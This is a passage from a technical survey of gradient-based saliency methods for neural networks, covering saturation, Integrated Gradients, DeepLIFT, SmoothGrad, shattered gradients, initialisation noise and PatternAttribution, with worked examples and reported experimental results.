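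Their other revision doesn't compare the two maps at all. It measures the complexity $\xi$ of each map, as the entropy of a histogram of its scores, and reports the relative increase after the whole network has become random:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e) - \xi(e)}{\xi(e)}$$

Here $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map after randomisation. A method passes if the value is positive. This measure avoids the bias of SSIM, but the zeros in gradient times input still affect it. In an image of a digit where black pixels have the value 0, four fifths of the scores fall into the same histogram bin before and after randomisation, so only the remaining fifth can change the entropy.

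Researchers still use the original procedure. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises an image classifier layer by layer from the output down and reports the absolute rank and Pearson correlations. It takes the low similarity as a sign that its maps highlight what the model uses, although a map of random noise would also have a low similarity.

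## Gradient saturation

Gradient times input gives a feature a score of zero if either the gradient or the input is zero. If the gradient is zero, both the gradient map and the gradient-times-input map leave the feature out. This happens under saturation, when the output has stopped responding to changes in a feature, even if that feature raised the output to its present level.

### Small networks that saturate

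Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate saturation with a network that has one input and one ReLU:

$$f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$$

The output rises from 0 at $x = 0$ to 1 at $x = 1$ and stays at 1 for larger $x$. At $x = 2$ the ReLU is inactive and the derivative is 0, so the raw gradient and gradient times input are both 0, even though increasing $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output by 1. The whole output at $x = 2$ comes from the constant 1 outside the ReLU, which is a bias and belongs to no feature.

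Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, use a version with two inputs:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

At (1, 1), either feature alone is enough to keep $f$ at 1, so the output falls only if both are removed. Both derivatives are zero at this point, so gradient saliency gives each feature a score of 0. Occlusion-1, which sets one feature to zero and runs the network again, gives the same scores because $f(0, 1)$ and $f(1, 0)$ are also 1.

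Saturation can also hide the reason for a *low* output. In an example from *Not Just A Black Box* by Shrikumar and colleagues, the output falls from 0.5 to 0.1 when the input changes from (0, 0) to (−1, −1), because a ReLU that had an activation of 2 switches off. An inactive ReLU passes no gradient back, so both features score zero. Shrikumar and colleagues also point to the sigmoid and the hyperbolic tangent, which control the memory gates of recurrent networks. The slopes of these functions are close to zero at both ends of their range, but an input that pushes a gate fully open or shut can matter a great deal.

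The scores jump where a flat part of the function begins or ends. In the one-input example, gradient times input is 0.99 at $x = 0.99$ and 0 at $x = 1.01$, while the output changes by only 0.01. Shrikumar and colleagues' 2017 paper describes the same kind of jump for a single ReLU with a bias of −10. As $x$ rises past 10, the feature's score jumps from 0 to slightly more than 10 and the bias's score drops from 0 to −10, although the output is still close to 0.

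### The Sensitivity axiom

Sundararajan and colleagues turned the one-input example into a requirement called Sensitivity(a). If an input and a baseline differ in exactly one feature and the network gives them different outputs, that feature must receive a nonzero attribution. In that example, the raw gradient and gradient times input both violate the requirement when the baseline is 0 and the input is 2.

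In the alarm example, the input (1, 1) differs from the baseline (0, 0) in two features, so Sensitivity(a) does not apply. The scores instead violate completeness, because they add up to 0 while the output has risen by 1. They do violate Sensitivity(a) at (2, 0), where only the first feature differs from the baseline and the gradient is still zero.

This matters for judging occlusion. When only one feature differs from the baseline, removing it produces the entire change in output, so occlusion always satisfies Sensitivity(a). It still gives two zeros at (1, 1). A method can thus pass the axiom and fail whenever two features are each sufficient on their own. Completeness rules out a map of zeros there, but as Sarpong and Commey note, it guarantees only that at least one feature scores something. (Their survey also gives raw saliency as an example of a method that may satisfy Sensitivity(a)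 without completeness. The one-input example shows that it does not.)

A companion axiom, Sensitivity(b), requires a score of zero for any feature the function does not depend on. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2021) lists both the gradient and gradient times input as satisfying it. A nonzero gradient therefore proves that the network uses a feature, but the gradient can also be zero for a feature the network uses.

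### Evidence from GoogLeNet

*Gradients of Counterfactuals*, by Sundararajan and colleagues, is the historical demonstration that trained networks saturate. They took thirty random ImageNet images and raised the brightness of each from black to its actual level. At each step they recorded the probability that GoogLeNet, a 22-layer image classifier, gave to the class it had chosen for the full image. Every curve flattened, even for images whose final probability was well below 1, and most had flattened by a fifth of full brightness. The logits and the activations of the intermediate layers also flattened, so the softmax was not the only cause.

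This surprised them, since saturated units are known to make training harder and one might expect a good network to have few. They suggest that the gradients of important features are large early in training and fade once the network has learned those features well, but they did not test this.

Their best-known example is a photograph that GoogLeNet labels "reflex camera" with a probability of 0.9938. Most of the pixels with high gradients lay to the left of the camera or above it. To test whether the network relied on those areas or the gradient was misleading, they blacked the areas out, and the probability rose to 0.9966. The gradients of the altered image were still highest outside the camera.

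The network evidently did not need those areas to recognise a camera. The experiment raised the odds of that label from about 159 to 1 to about 291 to 1, so the areas had been counting somewhat against it. A map of absolute gradients can't distinguish such pixels from pixels that support the label.

The brightness curves also show less than they may seem to. By the chain rule, the slope of a curve at brightness $\alpha$ is

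$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(\alpha x) = \sum_i x_i\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}(\alpha x)$$

At $\alpha = 1$ the right-hand side is the sum of the gradient-times-input scores. A flat curve therefore means that the scores add up to about zero, but individual scores may be large and cancel. For example, scaling both features of $f = x_1/(x_1 + x_2)$ by the same factor doesn't change its value, so the curve is flat at (1, 1) even though the gradient there is (¼, −¼). Any classifier that works equally well in dim and bright light will also have a flat curve. A flat curve is a problem for gradient times input either way, because scores that add up to about zero can't account for a confident prediction. It is weaker evidence of a problem with the raw gradient, and the camera photograph bears on that more directly.

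### A language model and a molecule classifier

*Gradients of Counterfactuals* also reports saturation in a language model, an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) trained on newspaper text. As the word embeddings were scaled up from zero, the model's output was flat near full scale in nearly all of twenty passages. In one example, the model assigns a probability of 0.5307 to "than" as the next word after "the shareholders claimed more".

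| Word | Gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0.0007 | −0.1814 |
| shareholders | −0.0021 | −0.1363 |
| claimed | 0.0054 | 0.1890 |
| more | −0.0009 | 0.6609 |

The gradients are tiny, and the gradient for "more" is slightly negative, even though "more" is the obvious reason to expect "than". Integrated Gradients gives "more" by far the highest score, and its scores add up to 0.5322. The set-up multiplies each word's embedding by a weight between 0 and 1, and the gradient column probably contains derivatives with respect to those weights. If so, the column is gradient times input for each word, and it accounts for 0.003 of a probability of 0.53.

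Saturation was much milder in a third network, which predicts whether a molecule acts on a given biological target. For 25 active molecules, the curves were flat only over about the last tenth of the scale. How much saturation degrades a gradient map therefore depends on the network.

### Pixel removal and bounding boxes

Sundararajan and colleagues also compared gradients with Integrated Gradients on larger samples. For 150 images, they blacked out the 5,000 pixels that each method scored highest, a tenth of the image, in steps of 100. Blacking out the pixels chosen by Integrated Gradients lowered the class's probability more than blacking out those chosen by gradients. They published this result only as a curve, and they warn that the probability may fall because the network was not trained on images with blacked-out pixels.

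In the second comparison, they measured how much of each map fell inside hand-drawn boxes around the objects. Integrated Gradients put a larger share inside the box for 82 of 100 images, and the average difference was 8.4 percentage points. They chose images in which the box covered less than two thirds of the picture and blacking it out significantly lowered the score. They note that an object's surroundings, such as the leaf under a butterfly, may also be valid evidence for a network's prediction.

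Neither comparison isolates saturation, because Integrated Gradients multiplies by the pixel's difference from black and the gradient map doesn't. Some of the advantage of Integrated Gradients could come from this multiplication, which lowers the scores of dark backgrounds. Gradient times input would have been the better comparison. The 2017 paper shows it next to Integrated Gradients for several photographs, but the only evidence there is how the maps look.

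### The softmax and the choice of output

Explaining a probability adds a further source of saturation. Because the probabilities add up to 1, the formula for the gradient of a softmax probability rearranges to

$$\nabla P_c = P_c \sum_{k \neq c} P_k\,(\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k)$$

The other classes' probabilities add up to $1 - P_c$, so the weights on these differences total $P_c(1 - P_c)$. The gradient's length is therefore at most $P_c(1 - P_c)$ times the length of the largest difference $\nabla S_c - \nabla S_k$. As long as the logits' gradients stay bounded, the gradient vanishes as $P_c$ approaches 0 or 1. The factor $P_c(1 - P_c)$ has a maximum of 0.25, at $P_c = 0.5$, and is 0.0062 for the camera photograph. For the word "than", it is 0.249, so the softmax can't be the reason for the tiny gradients in that example.

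The factor is the same for every pixel. Dividing it out leaves the gradient of the log-odds:

$$\nabla \log\frac{P_c}{1 - P_c} = \nabla S_c - \sum_{k \neq c} \frac{P_k}{1 - P_c}\,\nabla S_k$$

Rescaling a heatmap by its brightest pixel also removes the factor. The factor causes problems when someone compares scores between images or expects gradient times input to add up to the output. It also causes rounding errors. In 32-bit arithmetic, a class's probability rounds to exactly 1 once its logit exceeds all the others by about 17, and the term for that logit then disappears from the computed gradient.

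Suppose a classifier has the logits $S_{\text{cat}} = 6x_1 + 2x_2$ and $S_{\text{dog}} = 2x_2$. The feature $x_2$ shifts both logits equally, so it does not affect whether the classifier chooses cat or dog.

| Output explained | Gradient at (1, 1) | Gradient at (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit for cat | (6, 2) | (6, 2) |
| Cat logit minus dog logit | (6, 0) | (6, 0) |
| Probability of cat | (0.0148, 0) | (0.00004, 0) |

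The logit's gradient avoids the squashing but assigns saliency to the second feature. The probability's gradient assigns none to that feature, but it shrinks by a factor of about 400 when the evidence for a cat doubles. Using the difference between the logits avoids both problems, although the user has to choose a second class, and the map can change with that choice. None of the three helps if the logits themselves are flat, as GoogLeNet's were.

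Shrikumar and colleagues prefer the logit for their method, DeepLIFT, for a related reason. Suppose the output is a sigmoid of $x_1 + x_2$ and the reference input is (0, 0). At (100, 0) the output has risen from 0.5 to almost 1, and $x_1$ gets a contribution of 0.5. At (100, 100) the output has risen by the same amount, so each feature gets 0.25. The score for $x_1$ has halved although its value is the same. Measured on the logit, its contribution is 100 in both cases. For a softmax, they then subtract the average contribution to all classes, so that a feature that raises every logit equally gets no credit. The scores then explain the difference between the class's logit and the average logit.

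### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT on the small networks

Integrated Gradients fixes the one-input example by averaging the derivative along the path from 0 to 2. The derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the full rise in the output. In the alarm example, the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) reaches the flat region halfway, so each feature has an average derivative of ½ and a score of ½.

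DeepLIFT reaches the same scores without a path. It runs the network on the input and on a reference input and records how much every unit's activation differs between the two. For a unit with one input, such as a ReLU, its Rescale rule replaces the derivative with the ratio of the differences:

$$m = \frac{\Delta y}{\Delta x}$$

DeepLIFT then multiplies these ratios backwards through the layers, as backpropagation does with derivatives. In the one-input example, the sum entering the ReLU changes from 1 to −1 and the ReLU's output changes from 1 to 0, so the ratio is (−1)/(−2) = ½. The weights before and after the ReLU are both −1, so the overall multiplier is also ½. The input changes by 2, so its score is ½ × 2 = 1. For the alarm, the ReLU's ratio is again ½ and each feature scores ½. In the network whose output fell from 0.5 to 0.1, DeepLIFT divides the change of −0.4 between the features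 in the ratio 1 to 2, giving them scores of about −0.13 and −0.27.

Integrated Gradients and the Rescale rule still give zero to some features that matter. An example is $\min(x_1, x_2)$ at (3, 1), with a baseline of (0, 0). The output is 1, and the gradient is (0, 1) at every point of the path after the start, so both methods give 0 to $x_1$ and 1 to $x_2$. But $x_1$ matters, because raising only $x_2$ from the baseline would leave the output at 0.

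Shrikumar and colleagues designed a second rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. The network computes $h = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$ and then $x_1 - h$. With $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, the ReLU receives a positive input of 3 and a negative input of −1. RevealCancel averages each input's effect on $h$ when it is added first and when it is added second. The positive input raises $h$ by 3 if added first and by 2 if added second, which averages 2.5. The negative input changes $h$ by 0 or −1, which averages −0.5. The first feature scores 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, and the second scores 0 − (−0.5) = 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues discuss the same function and consider it "somewhat subjective" whether an even split is better than giving everything to the smaller feature. They are right that completeness doesn't decide between the two, since both sets of scores add up to 1.

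*IG2* (2024) describes a similar failure for the maximum of two features. On a straight path the smaller feature stays smaller, so its gradient is always zero. *IG2* changes both the baseline and the path, which gives the smaller feature a nonzero score.

### Costs, and networks without biases

Integrated Gradients requires computing many gradients instead of one. Sundararajan and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation model because it was highly nonlinear. They advise checking that the scores add up to the change in output and taking more steps if they don't. DeepLIFT needs only one backward pass after the two forward passes, but a programmer has to supply a rule for each kind of nonlinear function. It also lacks implementation invariance, and its designers left open how to handle max pooling.

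Hesse and colleagues remove the network's biases, which makes the path unnecessary. The logits of a bias-free ReLU network change in proportion to the image's brightness, so they can't level off, and gradient times input equals Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline. They trained three ImageNet classifiers, each with and without biases. The first two columns give the share of images for which the correct class was among the network's five highest-scoring classes. The last two give the average relative difference between gradient times input and Integrated Gradients.

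| Network | Accuracy with biases | Accuracy without | Difference with biases | Difference without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases reduces accuracy only slightly, but it requires building a new network, so it can't explain one that already exists. It also fixes the baseline at zero. In addition, a feature that is always 1 can take the place of a bias. For example, if $x_3$ is always 1, the bias-free function $\min(x_3,\, x_1 + x_2)$ is the same as the smoke alarm. At (1, 1, 1), gradient times input and Integrated Gradients both give all the credit to $x_3$ and none to the sensors.

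*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves that, for a smooth enough model, any method that satisfies completeness, sensitivity and linearity gives scores close to gradient times input, and exactly equal to it if the model is linear. The paper also cites earlier work as showing that Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT behave like gradient times input on deep ReLU networks. That can't be true of ordinary ImageNet classifiers, for which Hesse and colleagues found differences of 79% to 98%.

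Saturation may be uncommon on easier tasks. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a small convolutional network on MNIST and tried to turn one digit into another by erasing up to 157 pixels, chosen using saliency scores. Across a thousand images, gradient times input did about as well as Integrated Gradients, so they infer that saturation is not common on MNIST.

### Flat stretches inside Integrated Gradients

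Averaging along a path includes the flat part as well as the steep part. Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much each part contributes. They used 2,500 ImageNet images and three classifiers, and explained the logit of the correct class relative to an all-zero baseline, which is a grey image after preprocessing. They split each path at the point where the logit first reached 90% of its total rise, and computed Integrated Gradients separately on each side of the split.

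By completeness, the scores from the first stretch add up to 90% of the rise and those from the second to 10%. Yet the sum of the *absolute* scores was on average larger for the second stretch.

| | Inception-v3 | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average position of the cut (0 = baseline, 1 = image) | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.49 |
| Absolute scores after the cut, relative to before | 2.54 | 1.82 | 1.82 |
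| Similarity of full map to map from before the cut | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Similarity of full map to map from after the cut | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the maps, which is 1 if they are proportional. The gradients after the cut are smaller but stay well above zero, and the flat stretch is long. Their contributions mostly cancel in the sum, but not at each pixel. So while the small networks produce a blank map when saturated, an image classifier usually produces a map full of scores that have little to do with how the logit rose.

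This seems to conflict with *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, which found that the gradients for the camera photograph were nearly zero at high brightness. The results probably differ because *Gradients of Counterfactuals* differentiated a probability close to 1, where the softmax makes gradients small, while Miglani and colleagues differentiated the logit.

They also tested a version that keeps only the stretch before the cut. On Inception-v3, they removed pixels from most to least important and in the reverse order, then measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. The area was 0.284 for the first stretch, 0.249 for the full path and 0.157 for the stretch after the cut. Maps from the first stretch also changed less when they added slight noise to the image. The three versions ranked the same way on the other two networks. The shortened version explains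 only 90% of the change in output, which seems an acceptable loss.

*Integrated Decision Gradients* (2023) also finds that gradients are poor where the logit is flat, and concentrates the computation where the logit changes. In the paper's illustration, the gradient at just 2% of the path gives an excellent map alone. This is only one image, but it agrees with the measurements of Miglani and colleagues. All these networks are convolutional classifiers designed between 2012 and 2015, so the exact figures may not hold for newer designs.

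### Whether zero is the right answer

The zeros are arguably correct as local measurements. At (1, 1), a slight change in either sensor does not change the smoke alarm's output. Sensitivity(a) compares the input with a baseline, and the raw gradient has no baseline, so the axiom tests for something the gradient was never meant to measure. Shrikumar and colleagues reply that this is itself a limitation, because a gradient ignores how the output behaves over a range of inputs.

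This defence works for the raw gradient as a measure of sensitivity, and the camera experiment doesn't refute it, since blacking out large areas is not a small change. But the gradient may describe only a very small region around the input. At $x = 1.01$ the one-input network has a gradient of zero, yet lowering $x$ to 0.9 reduces the output. A zero gradient doesn't indicate how far the flat region extends, so it is poor evidence that a prediction is stable.

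Gradient times input is harder to defend, because people present it as an estimate of how far the output would fall if the feature were zero. In the one-input example, the estimate is 0 but the true fall is 1. In the alarm example, the estimate for each sensor is 0, which is correct if only that sensor stops detecting smoke. But the zeros are wrong as shares of the output. They can help in deciding whether the alarm can do without one sensor, but explaining what set it off requires a comparison with a room in which neither sensor detects smoke.

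## Noisy gradients and features that cancel distractors

Away from saturation the gradient isn't zero, but it can be very different for two images that look the same. Smilkov and colleagues showed this by gradually adding noise to a photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.01, too little to see, and recording the derivatives for one pixel's red, green and blue values. The network classified the image correctly at every step, but the derivatives fluctuated strongly, even relative to the largest derivative in the map. Smilkov and colleagues suspect that such fluctuations cause the speckle in gradient maps.

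### Shattered gradients

The gradient of a ReLU network jumps whenever a unit switches on or off, and depth can multiply the number of jumps. Consider a layer that computes

$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x - \tfrac12\big)$$

For inputs between 0 and 1, this function is a single tent that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. Feeding the output into the same layer again gives two tents, each twice as steep. After ten layers, the output still lies between 0 and 1, but the slope alternates between 1,024 and −1,024, so two inputs 1/1,024 apart have opposite gradients.

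Random networks are less regular, but Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found a similar loss of structure in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*. They built networks that take and return a single number, with 200 ReLUs in every hidden layer and random weights, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs. With one hidden layer, neighbouring inputs had similar derivatives, but with 24 layers the derivatives looked like white noise.

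Their proof counts paths. The derivative is a sum over all the paths from input to output, and a path contributes only if every unit on it is active. Suppose that each input activates half the units in a layer and that two inputs have a quarter of the units active in common. Across $L$ layers, a share $(1/2)^L$ of the paths is active for one input and $(1/4)^L$ for both. The correlation between the two gradients is the ratio of these shares:

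$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L}$$

After ten layers the correlation is about 0.001. Skip connections slow the decay to $(3/4)^L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. With both skip connections and batch normalisation, the correlation falls only in proportion to $1/(\beta\sqrt{L})$, where $\beta$ scales what each layer adds to the activations copied past it. For a 100-layer network, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.7 with $\beta = 0.1$ and 0.1 with $\beta = 1$. Without skip connections, batch normalisation makes shattering worse. In very deep networks without batch normalisation, most units are always on or always off, so the network is close to linear.

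The theory covers untrained networks, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. Its assumption about shared units describes typical pairs of data points, but a photograph and a barely altered copy have far more active units in common than that. The theorem therefore explains why depth makes gradients erratic, but it can't predict how noisy a trained classifier's saliency map will be.

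Max pooling also causes jumps in the gradient. If two neighbouring positions hold 0.50 and 0.49, a disturbance of 0.02 can move the entire gradient from one to the other.

Strided convolutions add a fixed pattern to the gradient. A convolution with a stride of 2 moves its filter two pixels at a time, so a 3-by-3 filter covers some pixels four times, others twice and others once. If all the filter weights and incoming derivatives are 1, neighbouring pixels get gradients of 4, 2, 2 and 1 in a repeating grid that is the same for every image.

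### How much of a map comes from random initialisation

Training starts from random weights and presents the images in random order, so two training runs on the same data produce different networks. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much the maps differ as a result. They trained 30 copies of ResNet-18, an 18-layer network, on ten ImageNet classes. The copies were about equally good, with accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each image they computed the average map $\mu$ and each pixel's standard deviation $\sigma$ across the networks, and compared their overall sizes:

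$$\mathrm{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert}{\lVert \sigma \rVert}$$

For the raw gradient of the logit, this signal-to-noise ratio was 0.59, so the variation between networks was about 70% larger than the part they shared. The shared part made up about a quarter of one network's map, measured by squared size. Unrelated maps would still give a ratio of 0.18, because random differences don't fully cancel in an average of 30. Across three architectures and two data sets, the ratio for the raw gradient ranged from 0.44 to 0.59. On the ten ImageNet classes, most of the more elaborate methods had somewhat higher ratios than the raw gradient, but only Grad-CAM exceeded 1. SHAP, which estimates a feature's average effect across different combinations of the other features, had the lowest ratio.

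| Method | VGG19 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.585 | 0.589 | 0.444 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.725 | 0.695 | 0.577 |
| Integrated Gradients with SmoothGrad | 0.724 | 0.681 | 0.470 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.978 | 0.650 | 0.587 |
| SHAP | 0.418 | 0.386 | 0.327 |
| Grad-CAM on the last layers | 1.370 | 2.363 | 3.171 |

Woerl and colleagues also trained small networks on Fashion MNIST to look for causes. Extra layers, ReLUs and max pooling each lowered the ratio, while more filters per layer raised it. The sharp corner of the ReLU is probably not the main cause, because VGG19 did no better with a smooth activation function. Starting every ResNet-18 from the same weights raised the ratio only from 0.69 to 0.83, so much of the variation comes from the random order of the training images.

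Averaging the maps of 30 networks improves the ratio about 5.5-fold. This helps researchers who use classifiers to learn about data, for instance to find which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will develop. It doesn't help someone auditing one particular classifier, because the 30 networks compute different functions, so their maps may differ and still all be correct.

### What SmoothGrad removes

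SmoothGrad averages over noisy copies of the image instead of over networks. With $n$ copies and normally distributed noise $\epsilon_j$, the map is

$$\hat M(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \nabla f(x + \epsilon_j), \qquad \epsilon_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

Smilkov and colleagues judged all their maps by eye. They got the best ones with noise whose standard deviation was 10% to 20% of the image's range of pixel values, and saw little change beyond 50 noisy copies. In a random sample of 200 images, they found the maps consistently more coherent than those of the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients, especially for objects on a plain background. Training the network on noisy images also made the maps look cleaner.

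*Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) distinguishes the average over the $n$ copies from the expected value that it estimates. The gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. With 50 copies, the sampling error is about 14% of the spread among the individual maps, and halving it takes 200 copies. Hill et al. (2025), in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*, try to avoid needing so many copies by computing expected derivatives layer by layer, targeting only the nonlinear functions that cause the jumps.

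More copies bring the map closer to the expected value, which is the gradient of a blurred version of the network:

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\nabla f(x + \epsilon)] = \nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}\,[f(x + \epsilon)]$$

A single ReLU with an input of −0.1 is inactive and has a gradient of 0. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 activates it in 31% of the copies, so SmoothGrad gives it a score of 0.31. This is the slope of the blurred function at a point where the original function is flat. For the ten-layer tent function, SmoothGrad would give nearly zero in most places, although the actual slope is always 1,024 or −1,024. Zhou and colleagues (2024) warn that a smoothed gradient is not guaranteed to represent the original faithfully. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) treats this as a trade-off. It measures how much fine detail the gradient contains, and counts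 the difference in detail between the original and the smoothed function as a loss of faithfulness.

Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2025) report in *AdaptGrad* that people usually set the noise level by hand or by a rule of thumb, and that the smoothing then introduces extra noise. They link this to samples that fall outside the range of valid inputs. For instance, the added noise pushes a fully white pixel above the maximum in half the copies.

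SmoothGrad does little about saturation. For the one-input network $1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$ at $x = 2$, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 raises the average gradient only from 0 to 0.006. SmoothGrad also can't remove the grid that strides produce, because the filters cover the same pixels in every noisy copy. Smilkov and colleagues concede that the cleaner maps may have some other cause, such as noise affecting some textures more than others.

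### Noise that moves the map

Averaging pixel by pixel works best if the noise changes the size of the scores but not their location. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, argue that noise also moves the scores. They studied a neural weather model for France and computed the gradient of its predicted rainfall around Paris with respect to the west–east wind high in the atmosphere. They then added noise to the wind data for 100 rainy occasions.

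At the lower noise levels, the forecast error rose by less than 1%, but the map's centre of mass moved by 10 to 15 km on average, and its highest-scoring point moved by up to about 32 km. In five-hour forecasts, which the model makes by feeding its hourly forecasts back into itself, the highest-scoring point moved by up to 115 km.

If the saliency map for one noisy copy of the input peaks at position 3 and the map for another peaks at position 5, their pixel-by-pixel average has two peaks of half the height. Essafouri and colleagues propose WassersteinGrad, which treats each map of absolute scores as a pile of sand and looks for the pile that takes the least total work to reshape into all the others. In this example it produces a single peak at position 4, which is tidier, but neither original map had any score there.

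The evidence for movement is weaker than the distances suggest. Noise that spreads some score evenly over the map pulls the centre of mass towards the middle, even if no feature has moved. The highest point of a speckled map can also jump a long way after a small change. Essafouri and colleagues also show that score tends to disappear from the original features and reappear next to them, but their calculation counts any difference between two maps as movement, so it can't rule out changes in size alone.

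The explanation for convolutional networks is also mostly theoretical. It relies on max pooling and on noise switching inactive ReLUs on, but the weather model reduces resolution with strided convolutions and contains attention layers. WassersteinGrad's maps were much more stable under noise than SmoothGrad's, but the two methods were indistinguishable on the five-hour forecast in a test that masks the highest-scoring points, with scores of 0.762 and 0.757 and standard errors of about 0.017.

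### A linear model with a distractor

Even a gradient without any noise can point to the wrong feature. In a linear model the gradient is the same everywhere, so there is nothing to smooth. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks*, give an example in which a model has to recover a number $y$ from two measurements:

$$x = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} y + \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix} \epsilon$$

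The first measurement is $y + \epsilon$ and the second is $\epsilon$, which is random and unrelated to $y$. For example, in a room with a humming fan, one microphone might pick up a speaker's voice and the hum, while a second picks up only the hum. The term containing $y$ is the signal, and the term containing $\epsilon$ is the distractor.

Subtracting the second measurement from the first recovers $y$ exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). These weights are also the gradient. A map of absolute gradients gives both features the same score, although the second contains nothing about the voice. Gradient times input gives

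$$(y + \epsilon,\; -\epsilon)$$

If $y = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 2$, the scores are 2.5 and −2. They add up to the correct output of 0.5, but they consist mostly of hum, and a louder fan would make both larger in magnitude.

The raw gradient can even rank the second feature first. If the second microphone is far from the fan and picks up only a tenth of the hum, it measures $0.1\,\epsilon$. The model must multiply this by −10 to cancel the hum in the first, so the gradient becomes (1, −10). Kindermans and colleagues conclude that the distractor largely determines the direction of the weights. Their conclusion applies to *structured* noise that several features share. Subtraction can't cancel independent noise in each feature, and in that case the smallest weights that recover $y$ point in the direction of the signal.

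Stefan Haufe and colleagues made this point in 2014 about linear models of brain recordings, where electrodes pick up a lot of activity unrelated to the task. Statisticians call a feature like the second microphone a suppressor variable. It has no relation to the target by itself but improves the prediction by removing noise from another feature. In their 2016 paper, Kindermans and colleagues noted that neuroimaging researchers considered gradients unsuitable for interpretation while deep-learning researchers relied on them, and they applied Haufe's argument to neural networks.

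The methods discussed so far don't fix the problem in this example. SmoothGrad averages identical gradients, so it still returns (1, −1). On a linear model, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT and Occlusion-1 give the same scores as gradient times input if the baseline is zero. A different baseline shifts the second score by a constant, but the score still varies with the hum.

The 2016 paper also tested MNIST digits with independent noise added to each pixel, so this experiment concerns noisy inputs rather than distractors. As the noise increased, the raw-gradient map stayed fairly stable, while the gradient-times-input map, which was crisp on clean digits, deteriorated. The result shows that gradient times input copies noise from the image into the map, just as it copies edges.

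### PatternNet and PatternAttribution

The weights alone can't reveal which part of the input carries the signal, because the answer depends on how the features vary together in the data. Kindermans and colleagues therefore estimate the signal direction, which they call the pattern, from training examples. Let $y = w^\top x$ be a unit's output. They assume that the signal in its input is $a\,y$ for some fixed vector $a$, and require that what remains, $x - a\,y$, has no covariance with the output. This gives

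$$\mathrm{cov}[x, y] = a\,\sigma_y^2 \quad\Rightarrow\quad a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2}$$

In the example, the first measurement's covariance with $y$ equals the variance of $y$, and the second's is zero. The pattern is therefore (1, 0), the true signal direction. Haufe and colleagues' method for linear models uses the same formula.

A unit followed by a ReLU needs a different estimate, because only inputs that activate it affect the rest of the network. The distractor has to cancel for those inputs but not for the others. With $\mathbb{E}_+$ for an average over inputs that activate the unit, the pattern becomes

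$$a_+ = \frac{\mathbb{E}_+[x y] - \mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}{w^\top\mathbb{E}_+[x y] - w^\top\mathbb{E}_+[x]\,\mathbb{E}[y]}$$

PatternNet runs ordinary backpropagation with $a_+$ in place of each unit's weights to estimate the signal. PatternAttribution uses $w \odot a_+$ instead, and starts from the output score. In the two-microphone example, it gives $(y, 0)$. Estimating the patterns for the image classifier VGG-16 took three to four hours on four graphics processors. After that, each map requires one backward pass.

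To find out whether distractors matter in a deep network, Kindermans and colleagues tested each unit of VGG-16. They subtracted the estimated signal from the unit's input and checked how well the remainder could still predict the unit's output. If the estimate is good, the remainder should predict little. Using the weights as the signal direction worked somewhat in the first layer, but in higher layers it was hardly better than a random direction. The learned patterns did much better in every layer. The test favors these patterns because they were derived from the same criterion, but it used 50,000 images that were not used to estimate them.

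Kindermans and colleagues also ranked 9-by-9 patches of each image by their total score and replaced up to 100 of them, highest first, with their average colour. The network's confidence fell by far the fastest with PatternAttribution's ranking. The simpler covariance formula, which solves the linear example exactly, did worse than gradient times input and beat only the random order. So solving the linear example doesn't guarantee a better map of a deep network, and the correction for ReLUs made a large difference.

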